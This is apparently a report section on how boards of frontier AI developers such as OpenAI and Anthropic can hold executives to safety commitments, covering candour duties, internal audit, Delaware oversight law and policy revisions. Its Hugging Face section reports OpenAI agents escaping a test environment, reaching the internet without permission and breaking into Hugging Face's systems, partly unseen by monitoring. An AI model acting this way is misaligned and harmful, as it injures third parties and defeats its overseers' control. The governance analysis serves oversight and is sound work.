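An executive responsible for several goals can justify almost any decision by citing whichever goal supports it. The economist Michael Jensen raised this objection in 2001 to the idea that managers should serve many groups at once, and the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita raised it again in 2020.

Executives can use OpenAI's Charter to defend opposite decisions. One of its principles is that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. An executive can cite that principle to justify rushing a model's release, or the principle on long-term safety to justify delaying it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five newer ones: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Adaptability means being prepared to change OpenAI's positions as the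 company learns more, so an executive can depart from any of the other four and still claim to act on principle.

Anthropic also has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, according to experts cited in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (November 2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

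Some of this breadth is useful. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Boston 25 News that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run the site, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty. A public purpose allows directors to turn down money for reasons nobody listed in advance. Anthropic says its legal form gives its board "legal latitude" to weigh the wider effects of a decision, such as whether to deploy an AI system. But an executive can cite the same latitude when the directors judge him.

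Courts apply broad standards all the time. They decide whether a driver took reasonable care or a director acted in good faith, although no statute lists every way of failing to do so. They compare the person's conduct with what others would have done in the same position, follow earlier decisions, and consider what the person knew at the time. A board could likewise ask whether another careful developer would have released a model with the same test results, and keep a written record of its rulings for later boards to follow. But the boards of AI developers have very few decided cases to draw on, while judges have thousands.

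A vague mission barely weakens a board's legal power to remove an executive. In the Delaware case of the chief executive who resisted oversight, the directors did not have to show that he had broken a particular rule. Vagueness does more to weaken the board's ability to use that power in practice, because staff and investors will compare the board's reasons with the executive's reply, and an executive can always plausibly explain how he was serving humanity.

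A board that replaces the mission with a few precise measures runs the opposite risk, that an executive will meet the measures without serving the mission. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, provides a small example. The policy originally required models to be tested every three months. In a review published in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late, but said the delay had helped its teams get better at drawing out what the model could do. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for this, such as letting the model try several times and taking its best answer. A board that checked only the deadline would have favored a weaker test finished on time over a better one finished three days late.

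Precise tests can also stop being informative. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly. Such tests could therefore no longer provide a strong argument that the risk was low, but they did not show that it was high either. A board would do better to use precise commitments to decide when to open an inquiry and a broader standard to judge what the inquiry finds.

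### From purpose to duty in six steps

To turn a mission into a duty, a board has to specify exactly what executives promise and what evidence would show whether they kept the promise. It also has to specify who judges whether they kept it, who can overrule that judgment, what happens to them if they break it, and how the promise can be changed. The table applies these steps to an invented rule, "no release before the required safety tests are complete", and to the regular risk reports promised in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

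| Step | Invented rule on safety tests | Anthropic's Risk Reports, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Nobody outside the company uses a new model until staff have completed every test on a fixed list | Publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months |
| Evidence | Signed test results and a log of outside access | The report and the comments of internal reviewers |
| Who decides | The head of testing | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
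| Who can overrule | The board's safety committee | The board, under its general authority; in some cases the board and the trust must approve first |
| Consequence | From a written warning to dismissal | "Appropriate and proportional corrective action" |
| Changing the rule | A board vote with published reasons, for later models only | The two officers propose and the board approves, after consulting the trust |

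In the invented rule, "release" should include previews and access for business partners, since a partner may launch a product before its safety review is complete, as Microsoft reportedly did in India. Someone also has to settle the list of required tests before any results come in, or an executive could drop a test that the model seems likely to fail. "Complete" should mean that qualified people have reviewed the results. Even then, an executive could complete every test, get alarming results from all of them and release the model anyway without breaking the rule. The board therefore needs a second rule about which results block a release.

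The weak point in Anthropic's procedure is that a chief executive whose conduct is in question helps decide whether he has met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' systems already create similar risks. This check is sensible because any executive in a race can make that argument.

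Suppose a borderline case arises under the invented rule. Staff have completed 39 of the 40 tests on the list. The last one, on whether the model helps amateurs make a dangerous virus, needs another nine days, and the interim results look reassuring. A competitor has just launched a new model, so on Friday the chief executive gives 200 business customers a "preview" and tells the directors the same afternoon.

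The chief executive broke the commitment, even if the final results turn out to be harmless. He will probably argue that a preview is not a release, but the commitment covers anyone outside the company, and the access log shows when customers first used the model. He may also argue that the last test was as good as complete, but the head of testing had not signed the results, and under the rule the chief executive does not decide whether a test is complete.

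Dismissing him for this would be excessive. He told the directors promptly, and he may honestly have thought that a preview did not count. But he could have asked the safety committee for an exemption before Friday and chose not to. A written warning and the loss of his authority over the next release would be a reasonable penalty. If he had told the directors that all 40 tests were complete, the same preview would justify dismissing him. The board might later decide that small previews are safe after 39 tests, but it should change the rule only for the next model.

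### Paying executives for safety

A board can also reduce an executive's pay. Anthropic's February 2026 policy includes seven governance measures, none of which ties pay to safety. Such a tie would often be too weak to change an executive's mind. Suppose a fifth of a chief executive's $10 million bonus depends on safety. If he owns shares worth $1 billion and an early release raises their price by 1%, he gains $10 million, five times the $2 million he could lose.

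Some executives may care less about money. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic's founders have committed to donating 80% of their wealth. That commitment weakens the financial temptation to release a model early, but it makes losing a bonus a milder punishment. Altman held no shares in OpenAI in 2023. Losing authority over releases would probably hurt such executives more than losing pay.

A bonus also depends on a measure, and an executive paid by that measure has a reason to prefer an easy one. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public safety goals and grades its own progress. Anthropic reported that, as of April 2026, it had met two of them by launching ambitious research projects on security and completing an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can easily understand these goals, but a bonus tied to them would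 reward launching the projects whether or not they made anything safer. (Anthropic has since replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.) A board might do better to hold back part of an executive's pay for several years and cancel it if an inquiry finds that he concealed a test result. The penalty would depend on conduct he can easily avoid, and he could not escape it by choosing easier goals.

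### Candour as a standard

Directors who disagree about how fast to build AGI can still agree on whether the chief executive told them the truth. Candour towards the board is therefore a useful standard when the mission is vague. Every other standard also depends on it, because directors need the facts to judge whether an executive has met them.

To judge whether an executive has breached a duty of candour, directors need to know what he said or left out, whether he knew it was false or incomplete, whether it mattered to one of their decisions, and whether he corrected it. False statements are the easiest to judge. If Altman misreported the lawyers' advice about a safety review, as Murati testified, a director could have found out by asking the lawyers. But he allegedly made the statement to Murati, not to the board. A duty limited to what an executive tells directors would not have covered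 it, so the duty should also cover what he tells the people directors rely on for information.

Omissions cause more argument because reasonable people can disagree about how important the unreported news was. Toner's dispute with Taylor and Summers over ChatGPT's release was about this. A board can avoid much of the argument by listing in advance what an executive must always report, such as releases outside the company, personal financial interests, failed or missed safety tests, security incidents and warnings from the company's lawyers. For everything else, it can ask whether a careful director would have wanted to know before voting.

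An executive can be candid and still breach the mission, for example by telling the directors that he will skip a test and then skipping it. He can also mislead them by accident if he does not know the facts, as Altman said happened with OpenAI's exit agreements. An executive should therefore have to make reasonable inquiries before he assures the board of anything, but the board should not count an honest mistake as a breach if he corrects it quickly.

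OpenAI's directors used candour as their standard when they fired Sam Altman in 2023, but they alleged a pattern of not being candid without giving an example. One verified false statement on a subject he had agreed to report would have been easier for them to explain and much harder for him to rebut.

### Who may change a commitment

An executive who cannot meet a commitment may try to have it changed. If changing it is easy, the commitment does not bind him. Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 is the best-documented case.

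Anthropic's original 2023 policy linked levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A chief executive who continued without those safeguards would clearly have broken this promise.

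Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains narrower promises to delay, which concern models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. That duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. In a close race against careless rivals, Anthropic has no duty to delay, although it made clear in version 3.1 that it remains free to do so.

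Anthropic said it made the change because its capability levels had proved more ambiguous than it expected, governments had moved slowly, and no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. A study by the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels in a way that was easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

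Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, so the executives it binds most directly write the first draft of any change. The board approves changes in consultation with the trust, whose trustees can object but cannot veto the text. Anthropic explained the rewrite at length in its announcement but did not disclose how the directors voted or what the trustees advised. Changing the public benefit in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation would also have required a stockholder vote, but the pause promise was never in the certificate.

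A justified revision of a promise and a gradual drift away from it can look much the same on the day of the change. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the reasons rest on new evidence or only on compliance becoming more burdensome, whether the promise was about to take effect, and whether the replacement would still cover the same danger.

Anthropic had some new evidence from more than two years of trying to apply its capability levels. It had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so the rewrite did not in itself break a promise.

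The timing is more awkward. Anthropic said it was acting before it reached the higher levels, and that the situation it feared, in which a pause would make the world less safe, had not yet arisen. But on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite took effect, it had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds for automating AI research, though it concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not. Changing the rule before a breach is better than changing it afterward, but the old promises might soon have become hard to keep.

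The replacement is better in some respects. Anthropic has to publish its reasoning about risk, and in version 3.2 it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of that reasoning and to approve the reviewers. These changes give the people overseeing executives more information. But Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments", and its duty to delay applies only while it believes it has a lead. An executive can hardly fail a standard that depends on what their own company believes. Anthropic therefore appears to have rewritten the policy for respectable reasons but left directors with less to hold executives to. It has also kept revising the text. Version 3.4, which it had reached by 8 July 2026, was the fifth version in less than five months, although Anthropic described several of the changes as minor.

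OpenAI explained less when it restated its principles. Altman's April 2026 list omits the promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it. He wrote only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. He also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but did not mention the omission. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company may still consider the promise binding. An executive could cite whichever text suited him, and OpenAI's change looks more like drift than Anthropic's rewrite does.

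Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause but allowed the board and the trust to jointly suspend it. The chief executive would have had to ask them to exempt a particular model and show that a pause would only help a less careful developer. If they always agreed, staff would come to see the promise as empty. But the directors would have a record of what he had told them about the model and its rivals, and could dismiss him if he had misled them.

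## What a board must know and how it can find out

Directors must learn that an executive has broken a commitment before they can dismiss him for it. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, as Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, and executives may pass on only what they think the board wants to hear. Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*. The directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives do the work and know more about it.

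Executives can keep a board uninformed without lying, because they usually decide what goes into the board's papers, which of their staff present them and how long the directors spend on each subject. For example, an executive can disclose a failed safety test on page 180 of the papers, where directors may miss it.

Executives themselves can also be uninformed. Schuett notes that dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unpredictably and go unnoticed even after its release. A board therefore needs some sources of information that bypass the executives, and some that start with staff several levels below them.

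### Internal audit

Schuett defines internal audit as a team inside the company that checks whether its risk management works. The team is independent of senior management and reports to the board, usually through a committee. In the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use, the first line is the people who make and sell the product. The second line is specialists, such as risk and security staff, who support and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in running the business. The head of internal audit tells the board how far it can rely on the chief risk officer's reports of how large a risk is.

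At an AI developer, internal auditors could check whether staff had run the right safety tests and read the results honestly. The people who build a model often test it during training, and they have good reasons to play down an alarming result. Schuett suggests that auditors sit in on discussions of the results and challenge biased readings. Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety policy. A pause is so costly that staff may persuade themselves that the safeguards are adequate. An auditor who attends meetings and interviews people has some chance of noticing this.

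When Schuett wrote, no leading AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function, though he could judge only from public information. He cites studies in other industries that associate internal audit with better fraud prevention and stronger controls. Those associations may exist partly because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors.

Schuett also describes how internal audit can fail. Senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors. A board can limit this by appointing the head of audit itself, setting her pay and deciding whether to dismiss her. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Audits also cause delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months to that work.

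*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical choices such as how much technical information auditors need, how often they should report, and whether they should be employees or contractors. Contractors are more independent but may make it harder to keep secrets.

Internal audit matters more when a company has few other people whose job is to challenge its engineers. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI moved its analysis of biological and cyber risks into the teams that build its systems. The article also gives the case for this change, which is that people can file warnings with a central team and forget them, while an analyst who sits beside the engineers may get them to act. In the Three Lines Model, OpenAI moved work from the second line to the first. The analysis may improve,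 but the board loses a source that did not answer to the people building the product.

### A safety committee with its own staff

A committee of directors reports to the full board and can ask executives for information they haven't offered. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said its questions before a final review had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. If executives need a committee's approval, the committee can get answers by withholding approval until it has them.

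A committee can still ask only about what it suspects. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that the committee consists of part-time directors and found no public evidence that anyone works for it full-time. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the company would give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs. The company may have done so without announcing it, but staff lent by the company would still depend on its executives for promotion.

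One remedy is to appoint directors who know what to ask. Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026 and wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he hoped to help it with his expertise. He also attends the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), so he can notice if its executives tell the two boards different things. But one part-time expert can't read every test result. Such a committee probably also needs several engineers who can see test data without asking permission, its own lawyer and a budget that executives can't cut.

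### Reports from employees

An executive's own staff are the people most likely to notice that he has ignored a safety rule. McCauley learned of the skipped safety review in India only because an employee took her aside. A company can make such conversations less dependent on luck by giving employees someone outside the management chain with whom they can raise concerns.

Schuett proposes internal audit as a channel for whistleblowers. Auditors are independent of management, so employees may trust them, and they work inside the company, so an employee can describe a dangerous capability to them without making it public. The auditors would then report it to the board. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could do the same, but they warn that whistleblowing is delicate and that a badly run channel could easily make things worse.

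Employees may stay silent out of loyalty or fear, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has reportedly increased that fear. Anonymity protects employees less than it seems to, because an executive can often guess which member of a small team complained. A board could also require its own consent before anyone dismisses an employee who has reported to it within the past year, though this would sometimes protect a bad employee who complained only to avoid dismissal.

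Directors also have to judge whether what they hear is reliable. An employee may be wrong or may dislike his manager. In 2023, OpenAI's directors relied on allegations they had barely checked. A channel for complaints works much better if the board also has auditors who can investigate them.

### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

An outside auditor usually reports to whoever hired it. Accountants check a company's accounts against a recognised standard, but no comparable standard exists for AI safety. The research organisation METR has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, but does not consider itself an auditor. Such tests can show directors what a model is capable of, but not whether executives followed the company's policy. Schuett found hardly any outside checks on whether executives did so.

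A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also limit what the auditor examines. After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They produced 91 pages, mostly about how the agents had worked together. The first warnings came in May, so their inquiry excluded much of what a director would want to know about OpenAI's managers. Directors who commission the review themselves can set wider limits.

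Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company for long periods. They can see tests that nobody thought to send to an auditor, and they can notice a problem while there is time to stop it. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting them, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators may come to think like the people they work with, and an executive who dislikes their findings may restrict their access. To be useful to directors, they need a contract that lets them speak to the board without an executive's permission and that only the board can end.

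### Incident reports sent directly to directors

A board can learn of problems fastest if a rule requires staff to report certain events directly to its members. For example, staff might have to tell the chair of the board's safety committee within 24 hours if an AI agent gains access to a system it has no permission to use. No manager would have to decide whether the event was important enough to report. The rule should also cover near misses, because several harmless incidents of the same kind may be the only warning of a serious one.

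Directors cannot read everything. Suppose a hypothetical company's staff and monitoring systems raise 1,000 alerts in a quarter, 10 of them serious. If the reporting rules send directors 90% of the serious alerts and 5% of the rest, the directors receive 9 serious alerts and about 50 others. After a few months, they may start skimming. A committee with staff can have someone sort the alerts first, but that person must work for the committee, or the executives regain control of what it sees.

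Several sources of information are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If internal audit, employees and embedded evaluators each have an independent 40% chance of revealing a breach, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, which would make the threat of dismissal a much stronger deterrent. But if all three rely on records that managers prepare, an executive can hide a test from all three by keeping it out of those records, and the chance of detection may stay close to 40%.

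### The duty to monitor

Delaware law requires directors to make some effort to find out what is happening in their company. The duty takes its name from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over alleged violations of the law, including payments to doctors who referred patients. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that a system exists to bring them important information. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this principle and said that directors breach it if they fail to set up any such system, or if they set one up and then knowingly fail to monitor it.

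Stockholders rarely win these cases because they have to show bad faith, and a board that tried but did badly is usually not held liable. But a breach counts as disloyalty, so directors may have to pay damages.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding for a company's central risks. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A stockholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received alarming test results, but the minutes contained no sign that they had told the directors. Blue Bell cited its compliance with food-safety regulations, but the Delaware Supreme Court said this did not show that the *directors* had monitored safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The court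 let the case proceed because the allegations, if true, could amount to a breach.

A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that directors did not discuss it regularly. They also alleged that, after the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and treated the crash largely as a public relations problem. The judge found that the stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach.

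Boeing's directors settled without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid $237.5 million. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, to keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate, and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear concerns from employees doing certification work for the aviation regulator. An AI developer's board needs similar channels, but Boeing's did not prevent a panel from blowing out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

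The duty protects outsiders only indirectly. Directors owe it to the corporation, so the Boeing money went to Boeing, and the families of the dead had to bring their own claims. Harm to outsiders matters in such a case because it damages the company through lawsuits, lost customers or penalties. Delaware courts have also been reluctant to treat a bad business risk as a failure of oversight. In the *Citigroup* case (2009), a judge dismissed claims that the bank's directors should have foreseen its losses on risky mortgages. Directors who knowingly let an AI company take a reckless but lawful risk could argue that it was a business risk too.

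A judge would probably regard safety as central to a company that builds advanced AI, especially where a safety law applies. An attorney general could argue that a nonprofit's directors breached their duty by failing to monitor a danger to the public, even if the business lost nothing.

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge ruled that corporate officers must also watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upwards. An executive who keeps a red flag from the board may therefore be in breach of this duty, although stockholders again have to prove bad faith.

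### The attack on Hugging Face as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team had noticed in late May that agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this finding was. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

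The table sets this chronology beside what OpenAI has made public about its directors.

| Date in 2026 | Events | What is public about the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices agents behaving in ways they should not | Nothing |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the test and advise that stopping it is not required | Nothing |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and resumes testing | Nothing |
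| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an alert and discovers that its agents were responsible | Nothing |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Nothing about what they knew beforehand |
| 24 July | OpenAI describes its review of the incident | The Safety and Security Committee is overseeing the review |
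| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings | The summary does not mention directors |

The only published fact about the directors' role is therefore that the committee oversaw the review afterwards. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson saying so on 24 July, and OpenAI (2026) used the same wording in its own announcement. "Oversight" could mean that the committee directed the investigators or that it listened to a briefing. The public does not know when the directors first heard of the incident, what executives told them or what the directors ordered in response. Not For Private Gain observed in September that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures.

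OpenAI's own account suggests that information stopped well below the board. If the leaders handling the July problem did not understand what a team had seen in May, they could not have told the directors about it. Nothing published shows that an executive hid the warnings. The incident is therefore only weak evidence that executives deceive boards, but it better supports the claim that a board can be uninformed even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

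Some channels would have helped more than others. Whistleblower protection would probably have made little difference, because nobody seems to have thought there was misconduct to report. An automatic incident report might have reached the committee in late May, about six weeks before the attack. Internal auditors had a specific fault to find, because OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models' thinking did not cover these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. A yearly audit could easily have missed the gap, but an audit before each series of high-risk tests might have caught it.

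A director might reasonably have ignored one odd event in a training run, but a quarterly count of such events could have shown her a pattern. An OpenAI employee said that related incidents had "been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI could reply that a board has no business following every odd event and that the May warnings look obvious only in hindsight. However, OpenAI wrote in its technical report, as quoted by Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its summary the same day it wrote "should have". "Should have" concedes more, and directors deciding whether anyone had failed in their duty would want to know which OpenAI meant.

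OpenAI has since tightened its procedures and is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test or approve its restart. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI's summary does not list directors among the people staff must inform. OpenAI could easily add a rule that the committee's chair be told of every such pause on the same day.

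Stockholders would find it hard to sue the directors over the incident. OpenAI had a safety committee that had delayed models, so stockholders could hardly claim that the board had made no effort at all. To show that the directors knowingly ignored a problem, stockholders would have to prove that someone had told the directors about it. A director can therefore be legally safer if warnings never reach her, as long as she made a genuine effort to set up a system to deliver them. The stockholders who sued Blue Bell and Boeing had first gathered evidence by using their right to inspect company records, including board minutes. OpenAI's stockholders could try the same, though they may prefer not to embarrass a company that plans to sell shares to the public.

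Government inquiries may reveal more. California's attorney general is investigating the incident, and on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to OpenAI Report Card, a scorecard by OpenAI's critics. For now, it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, because the law makes companies disclose so little. Christiano himself wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

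### What the rules now require

California has the most specific rules on getting warnings to directors. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks. AI developers may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the Act, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except any officer or director whom the employee has accused.

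This rule gives directors a source of information that the chief executive cannot legally withhold, but it has gaps. The Act may not protect an engineer whose job does not involve managing these risks, although California's general whistleblower law might. A quarterly report can also come too late. If an employee had reported the signs at OpenAI in late May, the company could have waited until August to tell the directors without missing the deadline.

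SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified on that ground. Developers must also publish a safety framework, and they face penalties if they break it. OpenAI wrote a separate framework for this purpose in May 2026. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than OpenAI's older, voluntary one because it applies largely to models in use outside the company, whereas an unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face. The new framework also says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, while the older one committed OpenAI to working with third parties on tests.

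After the attack, OpenAI wrote to California's governor in favour of stronger rules under SB 53, including independent audits. Illinois has gone further and will require audits from 2028. Until then, boards that want an audit will have to commission it themselves. Even a compulsory audit will help directors less if the auditor gives its findings to executives and lets them write the board's summary. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* argues that internal audit could help developers meet their responsibility to assess systemic risks under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

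President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These are the right kinds of channel, but the Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Schuett had warned in his article against relying on developers to adopt such measures by choice or to "grade their own homework".

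The Accord could still have some legal effect through the duty to monitor. If a company appoints an outside auditor who warns the board committee of a serious danger, its directors can no longer plead ignorance. Stockholders could then argue that directors who did nothing had knowingly ignored a warning. Directors therefore have a reason to act on an auditor's findings, but a nervous board also has an incentive to choose an auditor who won't be thorough.

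## A nonprofit that appoints the directors: OpenAI since 2025

OpenAI now has two boards. One governs the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit founded in 2015, and the other governs OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that has run the business since October 2025. The nonprofit used to manage the business through a company it controlled. It now appoints the Group's directors, who choose the chief executive, and it has a separate say over safety. To remove Sam Altman, the Foundation would have to act through the Group's board, whose members all sit on the Foundation's board too.

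### The powers the Foundation kept

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business and limiting the nonprofit to charitable work. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and OpenAI changed its plan. It set out the final terms in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments.

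The Foundation controls the Group through a special class of shares, Class N common stock. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the Group's directors, and can also remove them. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation "can replace directors at any time". In the memorandum, "sole" covers only appointments. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* applied it to removals as well, although stockholders also have a limited power to remove directors.

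The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, merge, sell its main assets, weaken the Class N rights or create most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors. The Group's board decides nearly everything else, including budgets, prices and contracts, balancing stockholders' interests against the mission.

The exception is "safety and security issues", on which the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Suppose delaying a model's release would lose the company $5 billion in sales, and a director fears that the model could help criminals break into hospitals' computers. On an ordinary public benefit corporation's board, she would have to weigh the lost sales, but at OpenAI she must ignore them. An executive could still argue that the sales would pay for research that serves the mission, so the rule does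 not keep money out of the discussion entirely.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how broadly it interprets "safety and security". In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. In September 2026 the group asked whether the safety committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Directors might disagree about whether that contract is a safety matter or a sale.

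### The Foundation's financial stake

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group, a stake worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors owned the other 47%. The right to appoint directors comes with the Class N stock, so the Foundation's control does not depend on its 26% stake.

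The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That increase would make the company worth at least $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. OpenAI presents the stake and the warrant as a way to tie the Foundation's resources to the company's growth. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would benefit the public.

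This worry seems justified, though the 26% stake probably matters more than a warrant that pays out in 2040. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion, so a 10% rise in the Group's value would add about $20 billion to what the Foundation can give away. A director who cares only about the mission could sincerely believe that $20 billion for medical research outweighs a small risk from an early release. Such large gains to the nonprofit itself weaken Hansmann's argument that a nonprofit's managers have little reason to cut corners.

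### Whether investors could end this control

Investors cannot appoint the Group's directors, but they can remove some of them. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites the Group's certificate of incorporation, a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can remove a director. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, which is three directors on the present board of nine.

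The Foundation's shares are not enough to block such a vote. Based on the stakes at closing, and assuming one vote per share, the other holders have 74% of the votes and need 66.7%, so about 90% of their votes would have to favor removal. Microsoft could save a director by withholding its votes, because the remaining holders have only 47%. Share issues since October 2025 have probably changed these figures somewhat.

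The Foundation would still choose the replacements, so investors could remove directors for putting the mission first but could not install their own. But a director may hesitate to delay a profitable model if she expects to lose her seat for it, even if she knows that her successor will share her views.

Investors cannot end the Foundation's control by themselves, but the Foundation's board can. Under the memorandum, the board decides whether to give up the Class N stock, and it could also approve a sale of the company. Its directors might argue that the proceeds would do more for the mission than the voting rights. They would have to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control or a reduction in the Class N rights. The notice gives officials time to go to court, but the memorandum does not give them a veto, so the Foundation's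 control depends largely on whether its directors want to keep it.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model whose test results fall within the company's risk limits. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors of the Foundation, can ask for more evidence, demand further safeguards or halt the release, even though the model is within the limits.

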